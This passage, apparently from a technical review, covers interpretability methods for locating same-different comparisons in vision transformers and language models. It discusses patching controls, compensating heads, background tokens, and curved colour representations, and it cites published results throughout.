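| Transfers the required colour from anywhere in the source | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always causes "same" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always causes "different" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
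| Makes the verdict random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Has no effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of base, a real transfer of colour scores 50 per cent on the control. If each object's tokens contained the colours of the whole image, the control score would be 100 per cent, so a score at chance rules that out. The high scores for the right object show that the transfer is real and not a random disturbance, which the control score alone cannot show. Reporting the two directions separately makes this pattern clear.

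### Which error each check detects

| Check | Error it detects | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Take the source activations from the wrong object | The information is not specific to the patched object | The wrong object turns "different" into "same" |
| Add the direction for the verdict a pair already has, or a random direction of equal length | Any disturbance of that size flips the verdict | The control flips verdicts about as often |
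| Remove random heads from the same layers | Those layers are fragile, whichever heads are removed | The chosen heads do no more damage than random ones |
| Repeat the whole search on an untrained network | The search or the map does the task itself | The IIA is nearly as high as in the trained network |
| Test on attribute values left out of the search | The subspace or map has memorised particular values | The IIA drops on the new values |
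| Restore the feature, and separately remove it | The feature contributes but is not enough, or has a substitute | Only one of the two interventions has its predicted effect |
| Patch the whole component that contains the subspace | The patch activates a dormant direction | The subspace has a large effect and the whole component has none |
| Compare patched with natural activations | The patch uses a pathway that real inputs leave silent | Units respond that are silent for all natural inputs |

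As a control, Lepori and colleagues added to CLIP's activations the direction for the verdict a pair already had. This is a fairly lenient control, because it pushes the activations further from the boundary between the verdicts and so may offset any disturbance the addition causes. Adding a random direction does not have this bias.

Comparing the chosen heads with random sets of heads is a stronger control when more random sets are drawn. If the chosen heads were no more important than others, there would still be a 1/(k + 1) chance that intervening on them did more damage than intervening on any of k random sets. That chance is 25 per cent for three sets, the number used for the relational heads in Gemma, and about 5 per cent for twenty.

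An untrained network gives a better baseline than the nominal 50 per cent, because Sutter and colleagues note that even the searches used in earlier work sometimes scored above chance on random models. The comparison is fair only if the searches on the trained and untrained networks use the same kind of map, subspace size and number of training pairs.

An investigator could test held-out values in the ViTs by learning the colour subspace from 12 of the 16 colours and patching in the other four. This would show whether the subspace is only a lookup table for the colours it was learned from, but not whether it relies on a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction in GPT-2 on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and called it illusory based on the results of that test.

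Tests of necessity and sufficiency can also miss a dormant direction. In the three-unit network, patching v is sufficient to change the verdict. Removing the component along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0, so v also appears necessary. Patching h₁ and h₂ together has no effect, which reveals the problem.

For attention heads, the two tests can disagree because a signal can be spread across several heads. Wu and colleagues searched the outputs of the heads in GPT-2's layer 8 for the position of the repeated name. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 lowered the IIA most, but head 6 alone gave an IIA of 0 per cent, and the two together gave less than 20 per cent. An investigator who ran only the leave-one-out test might have concluded that those two heads carry the signal, when it is spread over the whole layer.

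## When perceiving and comparing are not separate

A comparison is easiest to find when a network processes each object separately in early layers and compares the objects in later ones. Some accurate networks don't separate these steps. In the 2024 ViT study, Lepori and colleagues saw clear stages in the attention of CLIP and DINOv2, and less distinct ones in a model pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. In MAE and DINO, local and global attention were mixed throughout the layers. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent.

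| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Stages | Discrimination | RMTS | Photorealistic discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | Clear | 99.3 | 98.3 | 93.9 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | Clear | 99.5 | 98.2 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | Loose | 97.5 | 89.3 | 53.0 |
| MAE | 1.28 million | None | 98.0 | 93.4 | 52.4 |
| DINO | 1.28 million | None | 95.6 | 87.7 | 50.9 |
| None | – | None | 80.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 |

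Separate stages are neither necessary for an accurate judgement nor enough to produce one. MAE has no visible stages, yet it beat the ImageNet model on both tasks. DINOv2's answers on the photorealistic images were no better than guesses, even though its attention still went through two stages, if less cleanly than CLIP's.

They show when attention starts to cross between objects, but not what the heads compare. The photorealistic objects are rotated at random, so two copies of one object can look quite different. DINOv2 may be comparing them in its usual layers and finding a mismatch. If so, its errors should be mainly on the "same" images. Scoring the two labels separately would show whether they are.

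A network with mixed attention can also still perceive each attribute before comparing it. For example, it could compare colours, which are visible in any one image patch, in an early layer while it is still assembling the shapes. A map of attention by layer would then show no boundary between perceiving and comparing.

Lepori and colleagues suspect that the stages come more from the amount of pretraining than from its objective. The table fits that idea, but the models also differ in their objectives, so comparing five pretrained models cannot separate the two causes.

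In this study, interventions worked better in models with clear stages. Patching an attribute and adding a "same" or "different" direction both worked well in CLIP and DINOv2, and less well in MAE, DINO and the ImageNet model. An investigator may therefore be able to judge from the stages how easy a mechanism will be to find, but learn little about how well it works.

### Three readings of a weak intervention

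A colour patch that has little effect in MAE could mean any of the following:

- MAE has no separate colour feature. It might give each of the 256 objects its own code and check whether the two codes match.
- It has a colour feature, but one spread over several positions or layers, so that a patch in one place leaves the other copies intact.
- It has a colour feature in the place searched, but in a form that the method cannot find, such as a curve, or a direction that changes with the object's shape.

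The same readings apply to a "same" direction that fails to flip a pair's verdict.

To separate them, an investigator can run several patches on the same input pairs. The colour patches should use sources that supply the required colour but neither the required object nor the required answer, as in the earlier worked pair. The searches should learn from 192 of the 256 objects and face the other 64 only in the test. If every object has an arbitrary code, the codes of the first 192 reveal nothing about the rest. The readings then predict:

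| Patch | No separate colour | Colour spread out | Colour in another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations in all the places searched, from a source with the opposite answer | Works | Works | Works |
| Linear colour patch in one place | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Linear colour patch in all the places together | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Non-linear colour patch in one place | Fails | Fails | Works |

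The top row is a control. If replacing everything does not transfer the source's answer, the search has missed the places that matter and the other rows are uninformative. The bottom row needs its own control because a flexible map can produce the answers itself. This control runs the same search on an untrained network, where it should fail.

If all three colour patches fail, the failure supports the first reading but does not prove it, since a feature could be both spread out and curved. The evidence is stronger if the same searches succeed on a network known to have a colour feature. Lepori and colleagues trained networks that could be used for this check, with a loss term that encouraged them to keep colour in known dimensions.

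An intermediate score may also mean that the network uses different algorithms for different inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies DAS to GPT-2 Small doing addition. The model changed gradually from one state to another between layers 4 and 11, and every informative hypothesis about its partial sums was only partly accurate. The paper proposes combining several algorithms, with the input determining which one applies. In a ViT, an IIA of 60 per cent might mean that the network compares colours separately for some objects and whole objects for others. Scoring the patches by shape and colour would show whether the failures cluster.

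### Training a network to have the missing structure

Lepori and colleagues also tried to create separate attributes and stages through training. They trained ViTs from scratch on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, and added one or both of two terms to the loss.

The disentanglement loss acts at layer 3. It trains the network and probes together so that the probes can read shape from one half of a token's dimensions and colour from the other. The pipeline loss rewards attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and between the two objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For RMTS, it also rewards attention between the pairs in layers 8 and 9. The pipeline loss applies to a fixed random selection of heads. For each kind of attention, it is 1 minus the average attention score.

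The main results, in per cent, are:

| Task | Added loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | None | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| RMTS | None | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
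| RMTS | Both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

The paper's appendix gives a test accuracy of 91.4 per cent, not 94.1, for RMTS with both losses, and does not explain the difference. The accuracy on new combinations is 77.4 per cent in both places, so one of the test figures may be an error. Either way, test accuracy is more than 40 points above chance.

This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation across pretrained models, because the experimenters imposed the structure and compared networks that otherwise had the same training. It shows that the added losses can make a network succeed where it would otherwise fail, but not that every network needs stages. MAE reached 93.4 per cent on RMTS without them, although it had been pretrained and its training data included all 256 combinations.

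The losses also add information as well as structure. The disentanglement loss provides the shape and colour of every object, and the pipeline loss specifies which tokens belong together and which to compare. A fairer control for the disentanglement loss would provide the same labels but let the probes read both attributes from all the dimensions. A fairer control for the pipeline loss would reward the same kinds of attention in the reverse order.

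In the appendix, rewarding only attention between the two objects of a pair, along with the disentanglement loss, already gave 85.6 per cent accuracy on RMTS. Removing the between-object reward from the full set of losses reduced accuracy from 91.4 per cent to chance (49.9 per cent), while removing the reward for attention within objects reduced it only to 87.7 per cent. The networks evidently depended on training that encouraged them to compare the objects in each pair. They gained much less from being made to attend to each object alone, which is the step that distinguishes a two-stage process from a one-stage process.

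### Separate attributes and new combinations

If a network stores colour and shape separately, it should find it easier to judge a combination it has never seen. The correlation that Lepori and colleagues found between separable attributes and accuracy points that way, but the accuracies of the six models after fine-tuning on the 32 combinations support a narrower conclusion:

| Pretraining | Discrimination, seen | Discrimination, new | RMTS, seen | RMTS, new |
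|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 92.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| None | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On discrimination, no model lost more than half a point on new combinations, including the one without pretraining. The correlation there therefore reflects the models' general accuracy rather than how well they recombine attributes. The RMTS results fit the hypothesis better, because CLIP and DINOv2 lost at most 1.7 points while the ImageNet and DINO models lost 8.3 and 9.5. But MAE, whose attributes are less separable, lost nothing. CLIP and DINOv2 also had by far the most pretraining, which could explain both their separable attributes and their accuracy.

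The training experiments fit the hypothesis even less well. On discrimination, the network with imposed disentanglement lost 8.5 points on new combinations, while the one with imposed attention lost only 1.6. If handling new combinations depended mainly on separating attributes, the first network should have lost less than the second.

Later layers may mix attributes that an earlier layer kept apart. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, demonstrated this with networks that draw a bright spot at given coordinates. The inputs encoded the horizontal and vertical coordinates in separate neurons. The training data included every value of each coordinate but left out combinations in a central region. When given coordinates in that region, the networks drew several spots, resembling training images laid over one another.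 The measured separation between the coordinates declined from layer to layer. The networks learned to recombine the coordinates when changes to the architecture or the training data forced them to render each one in the image.

The spot-drawing result only suggests why the disentanglement loss at layer 3 might fall short, because drawing is a different task from comparing. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model can generalise to new combinations only if it represents the attributes in linear, orthogonal subspaces. Separation would then be necessary for generalisation, but the spot-drawing networks show that separation in an early layer is not sufficient. If the paper's result applies to fine-tuned ViTs, MAE's accuracy on new combinations would be a reason to look for separate attributes outside the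 object tokens of a single layer.

### Patching several places together

When perceiving and comparing are not separate stages, there may be no single layer that holds the objects' attributes before the comparison begins. Patching one location at a time can then give a false negative. Suppose two attention heads each carry the left object's colour to the right object's tokens, and either head is enough to produce the verdict. Patching either head alone leaves the verdict unchanged, but patching both flips it.

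*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general property of activation patching. The measured effect of one component includes its interactions with others, so it depends on their state. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, components whose importance depends on other components looked either irrelevant or more important than they were.

In an extreme case, Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied language models that infer a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", from five examples in the prompt. A simple classifier could identify the task from the last example's activations with 100 per cent accuracy. But replacing the activations at that position with those for another task never made the model switch task, at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activations of all the example tokens at layer 8 made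 it switch in 96 per cent of 50 trials.

That score is for a favourable pair of tasks, and the average over 56 pairs was only 16.7 per cent. Patching one to three output positions had no effect, patching ten worked 10 per cent of the time, and patching all of them worked 90 per cent of the time, so an investigator who added positions one by one might have given up too early. It is safer to start by patching every plausible position, confirm that the verdict changes, and then remove positions until the effect disappears.

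Patches also need to cover several layers, because a network can restore what a patch has overwritten. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) describes a baseline that measures this recovery by replacing the activation at one position and layer with its average over all inputs. For a match judgement, the investigator would replace the activations of the left object's tokens at layer 5 with their averages. If the verdict still depended on the left object, later layers must be getting its attributes from elsewhere, and the investigator could conclude little from a failed colour patch at layer 5. Patching the following layers as well would prevent attention from bringing the old colour back into those tokens.

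### Tracing paths between components

Joint patches show which places matter together, but not how information travels between them. Path patching, introduced earlier for search models, tests a single connection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of the connection from component i to component j as

sᵢⱼ = M(normal run) − M(run with only the signal from i to j replaced)

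where M is a measure of the output such as the logit margin.

Splitting the connection further helps with comparisons. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the query, key and value inputs of an attention head as separate connections between positions. The query comes from the token that receives information, and the key and value come from the token being read. The product of query and key determines how strongly the head attends to the token being read, and the value determines what the head copies from it.

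Patching an attention head's keys and values separately can reveal how a network compares two objects, even if no layer is devoted to comparison. Suppose a head at the right object's tokens reads from the left object's tokens. If it attends more strongly when the colours match, the comparison happens in the product of query and key, and patching a new colour into the left object's key should change the network's judgement. If the head instead copies the left object's colour for an MLP to compare, patching the value should change the judgement, while patching the key should have little effect.

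Path patching could also clarify the competition that Minegishi and colleagues describe in vision-language models. They report that the object and relational circuits are active at the same time, but say they do not know how the heads work together. Patching the path from the object head in layer 12 of Gemma-4-26B to the relational head in layer 28 would show whether the object head affects the answer through the relational head or separately.

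The number of connections to test rises quickly. A ViT with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, or 28,512 connections if queries, keys and values count separately, and more if each connection is also split by token. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) reduces the work by moving backwards from the output, dropping every connection whose effect is below a threshold and following only those that remain. *APP* (2025) cautions that circuits found automatically can be noisy and can leave out components that work against the right answer. Those components matter when the network compensates for an ablation.

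### Background tokens

Lepori and colleagues suggested that their ViTs may store information in background tokens, because object tokens attend strongly to them in later layers. In DINOv2, this attention stays fairly high throughout the network. But when object tokens attend to background tokens, information moves from the background to the object. Background tokens have to attend to an object to pick up its colour, and the attention scores for object tokens do not measure that.

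Independent evidence indicates that ViTs use spare tokens for storage. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that very large DINOv2 models store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own. In response, researchers added register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image, so that the network could store this information there instead.

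Strong attention to such a token can also have almost no effect. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) finds that some registers in ViTs have values so small that attending to them adds almost nothing, while others broadcast content to the rest of the image. Activation size is also a poor guide to how much information a register holds. In image-generating transformers, *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that probes recover the least information from the registers with the largest activations and more from those with moderate ones.

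Patching can show whether background tokens matter in a particular network. The synthetic images have a plain white background, so if the base and source have their objects in the same places, any difference between their background tokens must come from the objects. The investigator can patch the background tokens alone, the object tokens alone, and both together. The CLS token is left out because in the last layers it would transfer the answer by itself. If only the joint patch transfers the answer, the information is in both places.

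Adding registers might also make stored information easier to reach. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes earlier work that traced unusually large tokens in ViTs to a few neurons and reproduced their effect by adding registers to a frozen model. If a same-different ViT moved its stored information into an added register, an investigator could patch one token instead of dozens.

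### Components that compensate

Ablating a comparison head may have little effect because other components compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding these backups. The method measures the effect of ablating each head in the intact model, then removes the heads already known to matter and measures every remaining head again. The heads whose effect grows most are the likely backups. The second measurement is essential because, as the paper proves, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model.

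In a test on GPT-2 Small's choice between two names, removing the three main heads lowered the logit margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model.

To check that the selected heads carried out the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again, but fixed the outputs of the eight highest-ranked heads at their values from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The method performed less well elsewhere. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, its ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

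*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, rather than switching on when another component fails, as the word "backup" suggests. Removing the signal removes what they were responding to, so their opposition disappears, and this looks like repair.

An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish a switch from a steady response, because it tests only one altered value. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the signal in steps. If a component's activation is a(x) for the input and a(x′) for a matched input with the opposite answer, they set it to

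a(λ) = ½[a(x) + a(x′)] + ½λ[a(x) − a(x′)]

At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. As λ varies, another component's contribution should stay flat and then change abruptly if that component switches on at a threshold, or follow a straight line if it responds steadily throughout.

In four language models that judge statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the main signal. The proportion that opposed it may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for "true" or "false". Lines fitted at three doses predicted the components' contributions at intermediate doses with a typical error of 9 per cent of each component's range. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten testable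 heads also followed a line.

Gong and colleagues' findings don't rule out this account, because the known backup heads already contributed in the intact model and contributed more as more of the main heads were removed. For a match judgement, the investigator could move a comparison head's output from its "different" value to its "same" value in several steps and record how the other heads respond at each step. Heads that respond steadily can be detected before any ablation, whereas a head that acts as a true switch would show up only after the comparison head had lost enough of its signal. These tests should score direct answers, because a model that writes out its reasoning can bypass the ablated heads altogether, as Gemma-4-26B did.

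## When features are graded, curved or tied to familiar inputs

Swapping one colour for another works most cleanly if a network stores colour as a discrete code, with one fixed value for red, another for blue and so on. All red objects would then share the same value, apart from noise, and replacing it with the value for blue would leave no trace of red. Real features can depart from this in three ways. Their strength can vary by degree, so that two shades count as nearly the same. Their values can lie along a curve, so that a straight line between two of them passes through activations that no input produces. The network's comparison may also work only for items that resemble its training data.

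Swaps between real values can fail to reveal any of this. Suppose a network stores hue as an angle around a circle. The circle lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so DAS can find that subspace and replace any hue with any other. The IIA would be 100 per cent, just as it would be for a discrete code.

Breaking the IIA down by the values swapped sometimes shows patterns that the overall figure doesn't. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports that IIA varied fairly smoothly with the numbers involved, although the task used only whole numbers, and calls such variables graded. There were extra errors on large numbers, which the over-representation of small numbers in the training patches may partly explain.

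### Equality in rich and lazy networks

Whether a comparison extends to unfamiliar items depends partly on how much training changes a network's internal features. Tong and Pehlevan developed their 2025 theory for networks with one hidden layer, which receive two vectors z and z′ of d numbers each and compute

f(z, z′) = (1/(γ√d)) Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(vᵢ·z + vᵢ′·z′)

A positive f means "same". Hidden unit i has weights vᵢ for the first item and vᵢ′ for the second, and an output weight aᵢ. The parameter γ controls how much training changes the hidden units. At γ = 1, the rich regime, training reshapes them to suit the task, and as γ approaches zero, the lazy regime, they barely change. The training pairs all come from L random items, while the test pairs use new ones, so memorising the L items is not enough.

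A simplified network shows why rich training favours a general solution. Replace the ReLU with a square and fix each output weight at +1 or −1. For random items, a unit's average squared response is |v + v′|²/d if the items are identical and (|v|² + |v′|²)/d if they are independent. The difference is

|v + v′|²/d − (|v|² + |v′|²)/d = 2v·v′/d

If the total length of the weights is fixed, this is largest when v = v′ and smallest when v = −v′. Units that push the output towards "same" should therefore add the two items, and units that push it towards "different" should subtract them. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the weights with the greatest average margin have this form when there are very many items and training pairs. Their four-unit solution uses the same two patterns.

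For the original ReLU network, a less rigorous argument gives the accuracy on new items, for L of at least 3, as

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L)/(13(π − 2))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This comes to 91 per cent for three training items and 97 per cent for five. The dimension d does not appear, so longer vectors should not make the task harder.

A lazy network in effect takes a weighted vote of its training pairs:

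f(x) = Σⱼ bⱼK(x·xⱼ)

Here x is the new pair, written as one long vector, and each training pair xⱼ contributes a vote that depends on its dot product with x. This is comparison by perceptual likeness, but it can still detect equality. If the new pair matches, its dot products with matching training pairs have twice the variance of those with mismatched pairs. Because K is curved, this difference in variance slightly changes the average vote. The effect shrinks as d grows, and Tong and Pehlevan prove an upper bound on the error of order exp(−L/d²). In the worst case, doubling the length of the vectors would therefore require four times as many training items.

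Simulations agreed with both predictions. Rich networks developed the adding and subtracting units and were equally accurate at every d, while lazy ones often needed hundreds or thousands of items. Tong and Pehlevan then used three image tasks: matching bit patterns, matching shapes made of five squares regardless of rotation, and judging whether two photographs show the same class of thing. Richer networks generally needed fewer patterns, shapes or classes, but on the photographs the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because each is the best test accuracy reached at any point in training.

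A rich network has hidden units that respond to matches or mismatches whatever the items are, so a subspace for "same" learned from some items should work for others. A lazy network has no units devoted to sameness, but a DAS search on familiar items could still score 100 per cent by finding the direction of the output weights. The search results differ only when the source inputs contain unfamiliar items, because a lazy network may produce a "different" activation for an unfamiliar matching pair.

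A comparison that generalises need not be all-or-nothing. In the four-unit solution with ρ = 10, suppose the coordinates of one item sum to 1 and those of the other to 1 + t. For positive t, the output is

f = (2 + t) − 10t = 2 − 9t

The score falls steadily as the items move apart, and the verdict changes at t ≈ 0.22.

A gradual decline is the best strategy when the inputs are noisy. Tong and Pehlevan added noise to the items and calculated the optimal classifier. For a fixed sum of the two vectors, the classifier's log-odds of "same" fall with the squared distance between them, more steeply when there is less noise. With enough training items, rich networks approached this classifier's accuracy on new items, while lazier ones tended to level off below it.

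Networks can also turn graded inputs into discrete categories. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained networks to report whether two angles fall in different halves of a circle. In networks with two hidden layers, the first layer stretches the space of activations near the boundaries between the halves and compresses it elsewhere, and the second compares the resulting categories. A network with one hidden layer is about as accurate but does both at once. Rich networks, unlike lazy ones, gave correct answers for a region of angles left out of training. This task defines the two categories, so a network trained to detect exact matches might not form any.

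### "Same object" weakens with distance

The probe that Li and colleagues used to judge whether two image patches belong to one object was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs. About 73 per cent of those pairs came from different objects, so the probe could have reached that score while wrongly separating up to 36 per cent of the same-object pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, examined the same-object pairs separately and found that the probe's probability of "same object" depends on the distance d between the image patches:

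P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

The first term fades over a length λ, leaving a floor c at long distances. In DINOv3, the probability within the largest objects fell from 0.74 for image patches less than 3 apart to 0.50 for those 22 to 32 apart. The curves for smaller objects were similar. On a second set of photographs, λ was about 5.5 for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, with floors of 0.43 and 0.42. In MAE the probe was close to chance, so there was no signal to decay.

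Accuracy also varied widely between objects, which the single figure does not show. On same-object pairs, it was 97.5 per cent for the smallest objects and 61.6 per cent for the largest, which contain more distant pairs. The probe also had more trouble separating two objects of the same class, such as two cars, than objects of different classes. The gap was 12 to 13 percentage points, about twice that of a classifier based on cosine similarity. Singal interprets the floor as a component of the signal that represents the object's class and does not depend on distance.

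The floor is hard to interpret by itself. A probe trained on equal numbers of both kinds of pair would give every pair about 0.5 if it had no information, so a floor of 0.43 does not show that the ViT still links distant parts of an object. We would also need to know that equally distant image patches from different objects score lower. The floor varies with depth too. In DINOv2, it falls from 0.53 about a quarter of the way through the network to nearly zero at the output.

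The probe's training might also produce some of the decay. Image patches from the same object are usually closer together than patches from different objects, and Singal balanced the two kinds of training pair without matching them for distance. A probe that could read position from the activations would therefore learn to treat distance as evidence that two patches belong to different objects. Finding the decay with three kinds of probe doesn't rule this out, since all three could learn the same shortcut. Training probes on pairs matched for distance would test this explanation.

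Singal notes that a causal test is still missing and suggests changing the positional information. For example, an investigator could give two distant image patches the positional codes of neighbours and see whether the probe's score rises. The edit would show that the ViT uses the signal only if it also changed the model's later processing, such as how strongly the two patches attend to each other.

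### Overlapping colours

Vision-language models seem to store hue as a warped loop. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 100 hues by averaging activations and subtracting the overall mean. The directions form a closed curve on which the greens lie close together. The cosine similarity between two directions falls as their hues move apart, up to about 90° on the colour wheel, then rises again for some more distant hues. Two colours that look quite different can therefore have directions that overlap more than their distance on the wheel suggests.

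This overlap is related to how the models compare colours. In one task, three models chose which of 4 to 12 labelled squares was most similar in colour to a target. Savietto and colleagues measured confidence as the gap between the chosen answer's logit and the average logit of the others. They also measured how much more similar the chosen colour was to the target than the other colours were. This correlated with confidence at 0.78 to 0.84 when they used similarity between the colour directions, and at 0.60 to 0.66 when they used distance on the colour wheel. The two measures predicted which square the models chose about equally well.

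These correlations do not show that the overlap causes the uncertainty. Savietto and colleagues intervened on colour by swapping six basic colours, alone or together with shapes, but they checked what the models reported seeing, not how the models compared colours. In photographs, the models reported the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of trials. A direct test would be to move the target's hue along the loop and measure confidence at each point.

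Overlap also makes swaps less clean. To replace colour A with colour B, Savietto and colleagues use

h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

where v_A and v_B have length 1. The component along v_A is h·v_A before the swap and (h·v_A)(v_A·v_B) afterwards. If red and orange had a cosine similarity of 0.6, replacing red with orange would leave 60 per cent of the original component along red. A comparison with a red object might then still come out as "same", even if the network used colour exactly as hypothesised.

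The prompt can also change these features. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed the text before the image so that the image tokens could attend to it. A prompt to focus on colour increased each object's component along its colour direction, while a prompt to focus on shape mainly increased the component along its shape direction. Two colours may therefore be further apart when the model is comparing colours than when it is comparing shapes. The base and source should have the same prompt, and the investigator should measure the colour directions under that prompt.

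Song and colleagues also tested whether later changes to the image tokens affect the answer. They froze the activations of the object in question from a chosen layer onwards, which reduced the model's preference for that object's colour over another object's. The effect appeared even when they froze only the last layers, where attributes change most. But freezing stops all further processing in those tokens, so the effect can't be attributed specifically to preventing the colour from being strengthened.

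### When a straight line leaves the curve

If hues lie on a loop, the straight line between two of them cuts across its interior. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two hues φ degrees apart lies cos(φ/2) from the centre. This distance is 0.97 for hues 30° apart, 0.5 for hues 120° apart and zero for opposite hues. A straight patch is therefore a reasonable approximation for neighbouring colours, but halfway between opposite colours it produces an activation that corresponds to no particular hue.

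The path of the patch also changes the score. Suppose the network compares colours by their dot product, the left object is red, and the patch shifts the right object's hue from red to one 120° away.

| Fraction of the way | Dot product along the circle | Dot product along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

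The endpoints agree, so an ordinary swap gives the same result either way.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in Llama-3.1 8B. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving along the curve shifted the model's answer through the weekdays in order, while moving in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not adjacent. Over the whole path, the output probabilities strayed from those the model normally produces by a total of 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line.

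The curve should have some advantage, because it passes through average activations that the model computes for the days in between. The reverse experiment is stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, and the resulting path followed the curve better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for weekdays). The match was weaker for people's ages (0.47 compared with 0.24).

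Patching along a straight line can also make a model's answer less precise. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a language model's estimate of a distribution from a mean of 300 towards one of 700. When the mean reached 500, steering along a straight line had made the distribution too wide, while steering along the curve had kept its shape. In the synthetic tests of *Curveball Steering* (2026), straight-line steering got worse as the curvature or the steering strength increased.

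To patch colour along a curve, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. Render objects in many hues, with varied shapes and positions, and average the activations in the colour subspace for each hue.
2. Fit a smooth curve s(u) through most of these averages, where u is the hue, and check that it passes close to the ones left out.
3. To change an object's hue from u₀ to u, compute h′ = h + s(u) − s(u₀).

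*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to steer image-generating models along a learned curve. If the curve is a straight line, the formula reduces to adding a fixed direction. Adding the difference s(u) − s(u₀) to the activations, instead of replacing them with s(u), keeps the object's shape and anything else that sets it apart from the average. A smooth curve through averages is much less flexible than the unrestricted non-linear maps that can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm.

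### Interpolating between two colours

Intermediate values can show whether a comparison is discrete or graded. An experimenter can start with two red squares, leave the left one alone, and patch the right one with a series of hues between red and blue. They record the logit margin and the probability of "same" for each patch, then plot both against distance along the curve. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers. Each cell gives the margin, then the probability of "same".

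| Fraction of the way to blue | Gradual | Gradual, five times the scale | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 (0.98) | 20 (1.00) | 4 (0.98) |
| 0.2 | 2.4 (0.92) | 12 (1.00) | 4 (0.98) |
| 0.4 | 0.8 (0.69) | 4 (0.98) | 4 (0.98) |
| 0.5 | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) | 0 (0.50) |
| 0.6 | −0.8 (0.31) | −4 (0.02) | −4 (0.02) |
| 0.8 | −2.4 (0.08) | −12 (0.00) | −4 (0.02) |
| 1 | −4 (0.02) | −20 (0.00) | −4 (0.02) |

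The probabilities in the last two columns are almost identical, although only the last network treats the colours as two categories. The other network's comparison is graded, but its outputs are very confident. The margins fall at a constant rate in the graded network and jump in the categorical one. Investigators should also plot individual pairs before averaging, since steps at different places can average out to a smooth curve.

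A jump in the margin can also come from the path the patch follows. If hue lies on a loop and the patch moves in a straight line, the similarity judgement may jump as the line crosses the loop's interior, as happened with the weekdays. A jump that persists when the patch follows the fitted curve is better evidence of a discrete code.

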